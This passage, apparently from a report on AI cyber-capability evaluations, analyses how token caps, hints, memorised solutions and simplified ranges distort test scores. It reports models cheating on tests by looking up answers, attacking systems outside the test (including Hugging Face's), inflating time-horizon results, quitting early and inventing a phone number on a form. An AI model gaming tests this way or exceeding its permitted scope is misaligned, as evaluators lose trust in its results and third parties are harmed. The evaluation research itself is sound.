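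McFadyen and colleagues then checked whether the effect went beyond hacking by running six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with the same scaffold. Each model attempted each task ten times and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half of the runs the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other half it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. The table shows the average gain from raising the usual published limit (the most generous one, where limits varied) to the study's limit.

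| Benchmark | Subject | Usual token limit | Limit in the study | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Programming | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
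| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in mathematics and on the expert questions varied widely between models, and the mathematics result is based on only 12 tasks. The small gains in software also need careful interpretation, because they come from raising limits that were already high. When AISI instead raised the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens, performance on the two software benchmarks improved by about 25%.

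For hacking, McFadyen and colleagues used existing AISI results. Ten models had attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks with up to 50 million tokens, and five had attempted The Last Ones, the simulated company network, with up to 100 million. All ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks when they reached the cap, as were three of the five on The Last Ones. However, the threshold was low: a model counted as still improving if its score was rising by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens.

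The clearest example of a cap hiding a capability comes from the range The Last Ones. AISI reports that no model it tested could finish the range with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a cap of 10 million, even the version of Mythos Preview that finished six runs out of ten would have finished none.

Readers of published results often can't check for this problem. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources that reported scores on these benchmarks, such as developers' announcements and public leaderboards. Of these, 69% didn't state a token limit and 77% didn't state a time limit.

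### Time horizons

A cap also distorts estimates of how fast AI is improving. Many of these estimates use the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person rather than how long the model works. In 2025 the leading models had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes on software tasks, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

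To estimate a horizon, researchers fit a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. The usual curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, which can be written as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

where $P(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $b$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of $t$ at which $P(t)$ equals 0.8, which works out as $h \times 4^{-1/b}$. If $b$ is 1, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon. METR (2026) cautions that the two horizons are not independent estimates, since the curve has only two parameters. A token cap removes successes mainly among the longest tasks, so it pulls the right-hand end of the curve down and shortens both horizons.

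AISI kept a cap of 2.5 million tokens when estimating 80% horizons for its narrow cyber tasks so that it could compare new models with old ones, but said that this understates what the new ones can do. According to AISI, increasing the cap to 50 million raised the estimated horizon of the most capable models from about 2 hours to about 14. The trend over the past year also became about 60% steeper. At that rate, a horizon that had been doubling every 4.7 months, for example, would double about every 2.9 months. A government that planned its defences around the slower trend would have much less time than it expected.

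The direction of this result is more certain than its size. In May the longest task in AISI's set took an expert 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task in that set. Only six tasks took eight hours or more. AISI had timed people on just over a third of all its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It also said in May that, without the cap, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon at all. METR has more long tasks, 31 out of 228, but its estimates for the newest models are also uncertain. METR (2026) found that correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. An error of that size couldn't explain a sevenfold rise, but it is a reason to treat the 14-hour figure as approximate.

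### Why newer models lose more to a cap

A cap makes little difference to an agent that would fail anyway. An older model typically gets stuck early and spends the rest of its budget repeating steps that don't work, while a newer model may still be making progress when the tester stops it.

If an older model would eventually solve the invented 10-million-token task in 20% of runs and a newer one in 90%, a test capped at 2.5 million tokens would record about 2% for the older model and 7% for the newer. The cap would hide 18 percentage points of the older model's success rate and 83 of the newer model's, so a real difference of 70 points would look like one of about 6.

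Newer models may also need fewer tokens, which reduces the loss from the cap. If the newer model needed only half as many, the test would record 22%, and the cap would hide 68 points. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved more of the capture-the-flag tasks, particularly the harder ones, and used fewer tokens on those they solved. The steeper trend at 50 million tokens suggests that solving more tasks has mattered more so far than using fewer tokens.

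On a fixed set of tasks, the gap between a model's scores on small and large budgets eventually shrinks as models improve. Mythos Preview solved nearly all of AISI's longest capture-the-flag tasks on a small budget, so a larger budget could barely raise its score. Only longer tasks can reveal how much a budget cap understates such a model's capability.

### Where extra tokens made little difference

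On HealthBench, which grades answers in medical conversations, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work. An agent that has written an attack program can run it, see the error and try again, but a model giving medical advice in a test has no patient to examine. McFadyen and colleagues are less sure of the cause. They suggest that the models may lack the knowledge, the grader may fail to reward better answers, or the scaffold may not suit the task.

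Humanity's Last Exam, like HealthBench, consists of questions with no tools to check an answer, but scores on it rose by 12 points. Other tests of knowledge, such as questions about handling pathogens, may therefore not behave like HealthBench. Testers who want to use a small budget for a new kind of task have to show that it is enough for that task.

A larger budget also achieves nothing if the agent doesn't use it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two long research runs in which the agents could check their remaining time and tokens. Both runs used less than half of the budget for model use, and one agent declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline. On another benchmark, the testers had to tell GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. An attacker can do the same without any skill, so a test that lets an agent quit early may understate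 what the attacker would achieve, even with a generous cap.

In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, the software stopped a run when a model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. Of the runs that received feedback but never reached a right answer, this rule ended about 86% on FrontierMath and 99% on SWE-Bench Pro. More tokens alone would probably not have helped many of these runs succeed. On TerminalBench, by contrast, 39% of the unsuccessful runs ran out of tokens.

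### Answer feedback and the best of many attempts

Generous rules can also push a score above what an attacker would achieve. If the test software reports that an answer is wrong, the model can rule that answer out and keep looking. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing further answers raised success by 25 points with this feedback and by 9 points without it. The difference was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro, at 16 points with feedback and 13 without, and on the other three benchmarks the effect on success was not statistically significant.

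An intruder trying a password gets equally clear feedback, but someone following a model's instructions for growing a virus may wait weeks for a result, and even then not know which step went wrong. McFadyen and colleagues had hacking results only from runs with feedback, so they couldn't measure how much of the improvement at large budgets depended on that feedback.

The researchers' scoring was generous even without feedback, because they counted a run as a success if any of its answers was right. A real user would have to pick one. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks, and furthest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

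Counting the best of several separate runs raises the score in the same way. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The 97% figure is relevant for an attacker who can start again as often as he likes, but it greatly overstates the chances of one who has a single attempt before the victim locks him out.

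For attackers who can retry, Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI puts the price of a 100-million-token run on one of its ranges at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. At that price, an agent that succeeded three times in ten would cost about $280 per success. The measure also helps testers choose a token cap. With a very low cap, almost no runs succeed, so each success is expensive. As the cap rises, the cost per success falls, then climbs again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that will fail anyway. An attacker set on one particular victim may keep paying past the cheapest point, so testers who set the cap there can still understate what that attacker could do.

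Running more attempts does not make up for keeping each one short. Thirty runs of The Last Ones at 10 million tokens each would have produced no completions with any model that AISI had tested. Three runs at 100 million tokens each use the same total and might well include a completion. McFadyen and colleagues found a weaker form of this effect on TerminalBench, where splitting a token budget between ten runs was better than using it all on one only when the total was somewhere above 5 million tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has short questions, splitting was better from about 219,000 tokens.

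### Getting stuck early

An obstacle early in a cyber range acts as another cap, because it keeps the agent from reaching the later steps. Raising the token limit may not help. On The Last Ones, the open model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to about step 11 of 32 and then stalled. Its average result is weak evidence of how it would handle the remaining 21 steps if someone got it past that point.

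Mythos Preview's failure on Cooling Tower in April was of this kind. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. But AISI pointed out that the model got stuck in the office network, so the test never measured its ability to attack the control system itself.

Let $a$ be the model's chance of getting through the office network and $b$ its chance of completing the industrial part after that. Its success rate on the whole range is $a \times b$. If $a$ is close to zero, the model will almost always fail the range, whatever the value of $b$. But a criminal who was already skilled at breaking into office networks could do the first part himself, and then only $b$ would matter.

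By May, the newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in three of ten attempts. Since $a$ can't exceed 1, the best estimate of $b$ for that version is at least 30%. The result suggests that the April version may also have had some industrial skill that the test missed, but Anthropic may have improved the model's industrial skills between the two versions, as well as its ability to get through the office network.

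Starting models inside the industrial network in the April version would have settled the question. AISI plans something similar for Zero Energy. Mathur says the next version will test models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside, so that the later steps can be tested even if a model fails to get in.

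## Tasks with a known or planted solution

Known and planted solutions usually make a model look stronger than it is, because they spare it work that a real attacker would have to do. Missing tools and tight limits mostly have the opposite effect.

To break into a system, an attacker needs it to have a weakness he can reach. He then has to find the weakness and write a working exploit, which is a program or series of commands that uses it to do something the owner didn't allow. Let $e$ be the chance that a usable weakness exists, $d$ the chance of finding it if it exists, and $w$ the chance of exploiting it once found. The attack succeeds with probability

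$$e \times d \times w$$

A planted path sets $e$ to 1. If the testers also name a known flaw, $d$ is close to 1. If the model has memorised a published solution, $w$ is close to 1 too. An unintended shortcut, such as a flag left in a readable file, lets the agent pass regardless of all three values. The table shows these effects for an agent with invented values of $e$ = 0.5, $d$ = 0.4 and $w$ = 0.6.

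| What the agent starts with | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% |
| A planted path | 24% |
| A named flaw | 60% |
| A memorised solution | close to 100% |

### Memorised solutions

After a hacking contest, players often publish write-ups that explain how they solved the tasks, sometimes including the flags. Developers train models on large amounts of text from the internet, so the solution to a test task may already be in a model's training data.

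*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tested three older models, including GPT-4.1, on old contest tasks and on tasks from live contests, for which no solutions existed yet. The success rate was 14.4% on the old tasks and 6.3% on the live ones. Remembered solutions may explain part of the gap, but the live tasks may also have been harder. When the researchers told two of the models to rely only on their own reasoning and not on prior knowledge, success on the old tasks fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. That instruction may also have discouraged the models from using ordinary security knowledge, which a real attacker's model would be free to use.

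Another way to look for memorisation is to compare a model's performance on tasks from before and after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. *SEC-bench* (2025) did this for repairing software flaws, with 15 tasks on each side of the cutoff. On the newer tasks, GPT-4o did 6.7 percentage points better and Claude 3 Haiku did 6.7 points worse. Each difference amounts to one task out of 15, so the comparison could have missed even a large effect.

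The record of each run gives more direct evidence. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, at capture-the-flag tasks from four public sets. The agents found 1,056 flags, and the reviewers judged that only nine came from memory. But a remembered flag is much easier to detect this way than a remembered technique. If a model recalls how someone solved the task and carries out the same attack, the record shows a genuine attack.

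Testers can look for memorised methods by changing the task slightly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that altering the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks lowered scores by 13.3 points in one case and 15.8 in another. Testers could do the same in a hacking test by moving the flaw to another part of the program, though the altered version might also be harder for reasons unrelated to memory.

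An agent with internet access can look up solutions it doesn't remember. When Lee and colleagues gave an agent web search, its success rate on the old tasks rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. Its logs contained 63 cases in which it copied a flag from an outside source and eight in which it followed a published write-up. For one task, the agent installed a software package that contained the flags for the entire benchmark.

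### Known flaws

Many tests use real flaws that people have already reported. The agent gets a description of the flaw and has to show that it can exploit it. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst, explains that CyberGym, a popular test of this kind, has four levels that give the agent different amounts of information. Most published scores come from a level that includes a description of the flaw. The best single model scored 17.9% when the test came out, and several companies now report more than 90%. Those scores don't measure how well the models would do without the description.

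*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gives the agent even more help. It contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the agent gets the source code, a short description and the patch (the change that fixed the flaw). The patch shows the agent where to look, and some patches include a test that triggers the flaw. Lee and Brumley therefore treat reaching the faulty code as only a minimum.

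Exploiting a known flaw is still hard. An agent that can crash the browser has to gain control of the browser's memory, escape a protective barrier inside V8 and then run code of its own choosing. In tests published in May 2026, all nine models reached the faulty code for at least 38 of the 41 flaws. In the main test, only Claude Mythos Preview managed to run its own code, which it did with 18 flaws. Knowing the flaw therefore saved these models most of the search, but not the work of building an exploit.

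Some of the flaws had no published exploit for a model to memorize. According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview reproduced one that human researchers had failed to crack for over a year. The ExploitBench grader also rearranges the program's memory between checks, so an exploit that relies on a fixed memory address fails. Agents submitted 429 such exploits and got no credit for them. Rearranging memory prevents word-for-word copying, but a model can still recall a general technique and adapt it, as Lee and Brumley saw the models do.

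Evaluators could measure the effect of the information by giving the same agent the same task with different hints. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* describes a test like this in which the agent looks for flaws. The agent gets no hint in one version, learns the general type of flaw in another, and also learns the title of the original report in a third.

### Planted paths

A planted path raises the score even if the agent doesn't know about it, because an attack can't succeed where no weakness exists. In practice the agent usually has good reason to expect a path, since an instruction to find a flag implies that the flag exists and can be reached.

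This knowledge saves search because it tells the agent when to keep going. Suppose 30% of real networks have a usable path, and that an agent on such a network has a 10% chance of finding it in each hour of work. At the start, the chance of success in the next hour is 3%. After ten hours without success, the chance that this network has a path at all has fallen to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9^{10}}{0.3 \times 0.9^{10} + 0.7} \approx 13\%$$

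and the chance of success in the next hour is only 1.3%. A sensible attacker would probably try another victim. On a range with a planted path, the chance in the next hour is still 10%, so it makes sense to continue. The figures are invented, but the same thing happens whenever an attacker can't be sure that a path exists.

Knowing that a path exists also makes clues easier to interpret. If an agent on a range finds a password in an old file, the designers probably put it there for a reason. On a real network it may be one of hundreds of passwords that no longer work.

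Planted paths do make failures easier to interpret. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* points out that when designers plant a flaw, they know how difficult the task is, so a success sets a lower bound on a model's capability and a failure sets an upper bound. If an agent fails to break into an ordinary product, it may lack the skill or there may be no flaw to find. Failures on AISI's Zero Energy range are ambiguous in the same way, because the range has no planted path.

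### GPT-6 Astra with and without known solutions

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench before releasing it in September 2026. The model scored 100%, compared with 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that exposure to old flaws may have inflated these results. In one task, Astra received the description and patch for a flaw from 2023 and failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different published flaw, from 2024, and used it to run its own code.

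To rule out memorised answers, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). The scores, from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, appear below with Irregular's results on FrontierCyber. FrontierCyber uses real, current products such as databases, browsers and phones. Irregular gives the agent a goal, such as reading a protected file, but plants no flaws and suggests no route.

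| Test | What the agent could know | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | The flaw, and perhaps a solution | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | The flaw | 39.0% | 5.5% |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | Usually neither | 63% | 14% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | Usually neither | 30% | 15% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | Usually neither | 39% | 17% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | Usually neither | 0% | 0% |

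The two tests are scored differently, so memorisation may not explain all of the drop from 100% to 39%. On the original ExploitBench, OpenAI gave Astra full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeded. The new set has 20 flaws, and 39% of 20 is not a whole number, so the new score is probably an average over repeated attempts. If Astra had a 39% chance of success on each attempt at every flaw, it would exploit about 92% of the flaws at least once in five independent attempts. If it always succeeded on some flaws and never on others, five attempts would still give 39%. Under the original scoring, the new result would therefore be somewhere between 39% and 92%.

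The new flaws may also be harder. OpenAI notes that some of them may not allow an attacker to run code under the test's conditions, in which case no model could score 100%. Sol's 5.5% is also too low because the test limited it to 300 turns. With fewer limits, it scored 11.5%.

The check is more informative about Astra's lead over Sol. That lead grew from 21.5 points on the original test to 27.5 on the new one, even when calculated with Sol's higher score. It should have shrunk on new flaws if it came mainly from remembering old ones. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the new test, which it can't have memorised. But the check didn't remove all the help, because OpenAI still told the model which flaw to exploit.

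Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges and Sol solved 34. This is good evidence that Astra can break into some real products without a planted path. It doesn't show how much the known flaws in ExploitBench helped the agent, because the two tests differ in their targets and goals as well as in what the agent knows. Some FrontierCyber challenges also use old product versions with known flaws, although the agent still has to find its own path.

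Irregular assigns difficulty labels before testing, based on features such as the product's complexity and how closely security researchers have studied it. Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard, so the labels don't match how difficult the challenges are for these models. Nobody knows how many of the challenges have a solution. If all the Medium challenges have one, Astra solved 30% of the solvable ones, but if only half do, it solved 60%.

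A test with no published answers can still be easy for a strong model. In SRE-Bench, agents must work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Its designers wrote the programs privately so that no model could have studied them. Astra solved 88.0% of these tasks on a single attempt, and Sol solved 55.9%.

### Unintended shortcuts

Some agents get the flag without using the skill the test is meant to measure. This can happen because the test is badly designed, as when the flag is visible in a file the agent would naturally read, or because the agent breaks the rules.

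In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that all five models it analysed had sometimes tried to break the rules of its cyber tests. Unprompted, the models searched for solutions online, attacked systems outside the test or tried to get the answer from the test software. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the share of runs in which each model made an attempt: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Mythos Preview. AISI regards these as lower bounds because it may have missed some attempts. It found no clear link between a model's capability and how often the model tried to cheat.

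An attempt to cheat raises the score only if it works and the testers don't notice. AISI reviews the records of its runs by hand and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has affected its published results. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, found successful cheating in older tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models. It occurred in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, and 4.8% on a test of known flaws in web software.

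Milner and colleagues found a much larger problem because they counted a flag as earned only if the record showed an attack that led to it, whether or not the agent had broken a rule. Between 62% and 87% of the flags met this standard, depending on the set of tasks. Applying it lowered every model's score by 17% to 23% and changed the ranking of the models. The standard is too strict in some cases, though. The reviewers judged that models had worked out 115 flags by reasoning alone, which can be a valid way to solve a cryptography puzzle.

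Testers can't correct a false pass simply by changing it to a fail, because an agent that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task properly. How they count such runs can greatly change the result, as METR (2026) found when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. R&D World reports that the model's 50% time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It is better to close the shortcut and run the task again.

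A false pass can also reveal a different dangerous skill. In CAISI's test of web software, some agents were supposed to exploit a particular flaw to make a server stop responding, but they overloaded it with data instead. Their passes didn't show whether they could exploit the flaw, but an attacker who wanted to take a hospital's website offline wouldn't care which method worked. Overloading a server is an old and fairly simple attack, though, so this skill adds little to what criminals can already do.

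Attacks on systems outside a test are more worrying. OpenAI reports that agents running ExploitGym, another test of known flaws, compromised the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. According to The Decoder, they were looking for a solution to the benchmark. Any flag they obtained this way would not show that they could exploit the intended flaw. But the break-in is better evidence of real-world capability than a pass would have been, because the agents attacked a real company's systems, where no tester had planted a way in.

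### When a published exploit is enough

A model can be as dangerous as it looks even when the task it solved has a known solution. Many organisations take months to install patches, because an update may interrupt their work or because nobody remembers that a machine exists. An attacker can break into one of these systems without finding a new flaw. He needs to recognise the old software, recall or look up an exploit that works on it and adapt the exploit to that machine, and a model that does this well is useful to him.

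CAISI defines solution contamination as information that goes beyond what the test intended and what would be available in the realistic setting. A published exploit is contamination if the claim concerns attacks on fully patched systems, but not if it concerns attacks on a small firm running two-year-old software. The firm's attacker would have the same exploit, so withholding it from the agent would make the test understate the danger.

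In ExploitBench, Astra was tested on a browser flaw from 2023 but exploited one from 2024 instead. As a test of whether it could exploit the 2023 flaw, the result was a false pass. But a browser that still had the 2023 flaw could easily have the 2024 one too, and Astra's exploit would work on it. To avoid such passes, ExploitGym gives credit only when the agent uses the intended flaw. This is sensible for measuring skill with a particular flaw, but it would underestimate an attacker who is free to use any flaw.

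A model can be much more likely to succeed when it has several flaws to choose from. If it has a 39% chance of exploiting any one recent flaw, and a browser is missing the patches for three, the chance that at least one exploit works is about 77%, assuming the three chances are independent. They probably aren't fully independent, since a model that fails to exploit one flaw may fail with similar ones for the same reason, so the true figure would be somewhat lower.

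A successful exploit is also only part of an attack. Running code inside V8 usually doesn't give an attacker control of the computer, because Chrome has another barrier around V8. Lee and Brumley caution that ExploitBench doesn't measure whether an exploit can evade security software or work when the attacker doesn't know which version the victim is running. A high score can therefore overstate a model's ability to attack an unpatched computer, even though recalling the exploit was fair.

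If a model's pass depends on recalling the flag from a past contest, the result overstates what the model could do to a real victim, because the flag is useless outside that contest. A recalled technique, however, can work on any system with the same weakness.

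## Targets simpler than real ones

Even when a simulated network has no planted path, it is usually much smaller and tidier than a real one. The Last Ones has about 20 machines, and *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes others with about 20 and 30. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents and ten security professionals on a large university's real computer science network of about 8,000 machines.

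A simpler target isn't always easier. The table lists what simulated targets usually lack and how each gap can make a test overstate or understate capability.

| Missing from the simulation | How this can raise the result | How this can lower the result |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of machines | There is less to search | There are fewer ways in |
| Cloud services | There are fewer kinds of access control to understand | There are fewer permissions that somebody may have set wrongly |
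| Real users | Nobody changes a password or moves a file during the attack | There is nobody to deceive |
| Old and irregular systems | The agent meets fewer unfamiliar devices | Fewer machines have unrepaired flaws |
| Irrelevant data | There are fewer false leads | There are fewer forgotten passwords to find |
| A goal beyond one string or password | The agent can stop before doing any harm | Other valuable finds earn no credit |

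### Size

Suppose each machine on a network independently has a 0.1% chance of having a flaw that would let an attacker in. The chance that a network of $n$ machines has at least one such flaw is

$$1 - 0.999^n$$

which is about 2% for 20 machines and more than 99.9% for 8,000.

The attacker still has to find the flaw. About eight machines on the larger network would have one, and an agent that checked machines in random order would need to check about 890 on average to find the first. On a 20-machine range with one planted flaw, it would need to check about ten. The large network is therefore harder than a small range with a planted flaw, but far easier than a small range without one, if the agent can check thousands of machines with little effort.

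The university network had many ways in. The ten professionals found 49 different flaws between them. Most of the professionals found the same two, but most of the other flaws were each found by only one or two people. The best agent used ARTEMIS, a scaffold that Lin and colleagues built, in which a supervising model directs several others at once. The agent found nine valid flaws and scored higher than nine of the ten professionals.

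ARTEMIS also missed flaws that the professionals found. Lin and colleagues picked four of these and gave the agent hints, from the machine's address to a detailed description of the flaw. It found all four at least once. This suggests that its main difficulty was noticing the right flaw among thousands of machines, a difficulty that a small test range mostly removes.

A small target can also hide the value of a good scaffold. On the capture-the-flag set Cybench, GPT-5 solved 45.9% of tasks with an older scaffold, CyAgent, and 48.6% with ARTEMIS, a difference that could be due to chance. On the university network, GPT-5 scored 19.4 points with CyAgent and 53.2 with ARTEMIS. CyAgent ended its own run in under two hours, while ARTEMIS ran for the full ten hours that counted. Testers who chose a scaffold by its Cybench score would have seen no reason to prefer ARTEMIS, and could have badly understated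 what GPT-5 can do on a large network. But each combination ran only once on the live network, and the same researchers built ARTEMIS and designed the scoring.

### Users, old machines and clutter

A simulated network without staff closes off some common ways in, such as tricking an employee into opening a malicious file or reusing a leaked password. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a test that restores some of these methods, with simulated employees whose caution varies by role and recordings of meetings in which somebody mentions a password. Tests on real networks may also leave these methods out. The university's rules banned deceiving staff, so even that test could have understated what a criminal would achieve.

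Real users also make an attack more confusing for the attacker, because they change passwords, switch off laptops and move files. This matters most to an attacker who already has a working password and doesn't need to deceive anyone. For that attacker, a range without users is more likely to overstate the chance of success.

Old machines can be easier for an agent to break into than for a person. In the university test, six of the ten professionals found a flaw in a system for managing a server remotely, but none of them got into an older server with the same flaw because modern browsers refused to load its outdated web page. ARTEMIS works by typing commands, so it reached the page without a browser and broke in. The professionals did better with another remote-control tool, which gave access to Windows machines through a graphical interface. Eight of the ten used it to take control, while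 ARTEMIS reported some minor flaws in the tool and moved on.

That habit of moving on also explains why, in the trials with hints, ARTEMIS tended to miss the intended flaw when it reported more of the others. A range with few minor flaws has little to distract an agent. It also hides how false alarms would hinder an attacker. ARTEMIS reported successful logins with default passwords when the server had sent it back to the login page, and a criminal who trusted such reports would waste time on access he didn't have.

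It is less clear whether leaving out cloud services makes a simulated target easier or harder to attack. According to Help Net Security, AISI noted that Zero Energy's lack of cloud services is unusual today, since most organisations rely on cloud providers to check who is logging in. A large provider may secure its own machines better than a small firm could. But the firm still decides what each of its users may do, and a single wrong setting can expose many systems.

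The goal of a test is often narrow as well. In Zero Energy, the agent had to recover a scrambled form of one administrator's password. A ransomware gang would still have to find the valuable files, copy them out and disable the backups, so the agent's success rate overstates how often the gang would complete its attack. The score can also understate what an agent can do, because an agent that never reaches the administrator's password may still have reached the payroll records and gets no credit for that.

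### From single steps to a whole attack

An agent can be good at every step of an attack and still often fail to complete it. If it succeeds at each of five independent steps 90% of the time, it completes all five

$$0.9^5 \approx 59\%$$

of the time. With 32 steps, the length of The Last Ones, the figure falls to about 3%. Mythos Preview finished that range in three of ten runs in April, which corresponds to about 96% per step if all steps are independent and equally hard.

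Steps in a real attack are rarely independent, because a model that lacks one skill may fail several steps for the same reason. Five steps that each succeed 90% of the time would give a success rate of 90% for the whole chain if all the failures fell in the same runs, and 50% if every failure fell in a different run.

A test of single skills tends to overstate success at a whole attack. According to Irregular, models commonly write code or analyse a network well, yet fail when they have to put such tasks in order or correct their own mistakes. Irregular concludes that tests of single tasks underestimate the risk, but its observation supports the opposite conclusion, since a model that can't combine its skills is less dangerous than its scores on separate tasks suggest.

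Retries can close much of the gap. If an agent has a 90% chance at each step and gets two independent tries, it succeeds at 99% of steps and completes a five-step chain 95% of the time. But a second try helps little if the first failed because the model lacks the skill, and it may be impossible if the first crashed the server. A real network may also offer a second route. With two independent five-step routes and no retries, the same agent would complete at least one 83% of the time.

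### Recovering from obstacles in a real task

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that standard tests can overstate or understate what AI can do. Developers can train a model on any task precise enough for a computer to grade, which can raise its scores more than it improves the model's work elsewhere. An agent can also fail a test because of an obstacle that has little to do with the skill being tested, such as a CAPTCHA.

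Some researchers recommend adding "open-world evaluations", in which an agent attempts one long task, or a few, usually in a real setting. People may help the agent past incidental obstacles, and evaluators study the record of the run instead of relying on a score.

In the researchers' first test of this kind, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get Apple to publish it. The agent built and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People stepped in five times. Four of these interventions dealt with a software crash or with approvals that required a person, so they didn't reflect the agent's ability. The fifth was needed because the agent had lost track of login details the researchers had given it. After a person suggested using them again, it found a stored access key and carried on.

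An unattended test could have ended in failure at any of these obstacles. Because the agent had help, the result is a poor guide to what it can do alone, but a more realistic guide to what it can do for an attacker who supervises it.

The record of the run also shows that the app's sound switch did nothing and that the agent invented a phone number for Apple's form. Apple published the app anyway, so the final outcome hid these problems. Because there was only one attempt, the success is compatible at the 95% level with any long-run success rate above about 2.5%. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such tests can't rank models and may provide little evidence about reliability. The tests are mainly useful for showing early that something has become possible.

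### AISI's attack on its own cloud

AISI has tried a similar approach with hacking. Its *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which staff used several models to attack the institute's own research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud. The target was a staging version, a separate copy where engineers try out changes. It held no real data and had no ordinary users, but its defences matched those of the live platform, and the flaws found in the exercise applied to both.

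AISI assumed the attacker already had a researcher's access to one virtual machine. From there, the agent tried to gain further permissions, reach other researchers' data or steal login credentials. Staff used three methods. In the first, a coding agent reviewed the platform's private source code. In the second, an agent attacked the staging system on its own. In the third, a security researcher directed the model, approved each action and followed the best leads by hand.

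The source-code review produced the most reports of serious flaws but also the most false alarms. Experienced engineers found that many of the flaws were less serious than the model had rated them, or impossible to exploit because of a protection elsewhere. The review was the easiest method to start but took the most human time.

The other two methods both found a serious flaw in how the platform kept its users apart. An ordinary user could chain five independent steps to reach other people's work and data without those people doing anything. AISI's engineers could follow the attack once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it using less than £150 of tokens, and the whole exercise used less than £1,000 of them.

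This discovery is stronger evidence about real targets than a success on a range, because nobody had planted the flaw and the platform existed for another purpose. It also shows how a cloud system can give an attacker an opening that a network without cloud services would lack. But it is evidence about an attacker who already has insider access. AISI doesn't report how many attempts failed, so there is no success rate to compare with those from the ranges.

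In AISI's test, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, so a company with only that system might have had no warning. A more advanced system flagged some of the agent's aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to take on other identities and unexpected network traffic. These alerts don't show that a security team would have stopped the attack, since AISI didn't test how quickly anyone could respond.

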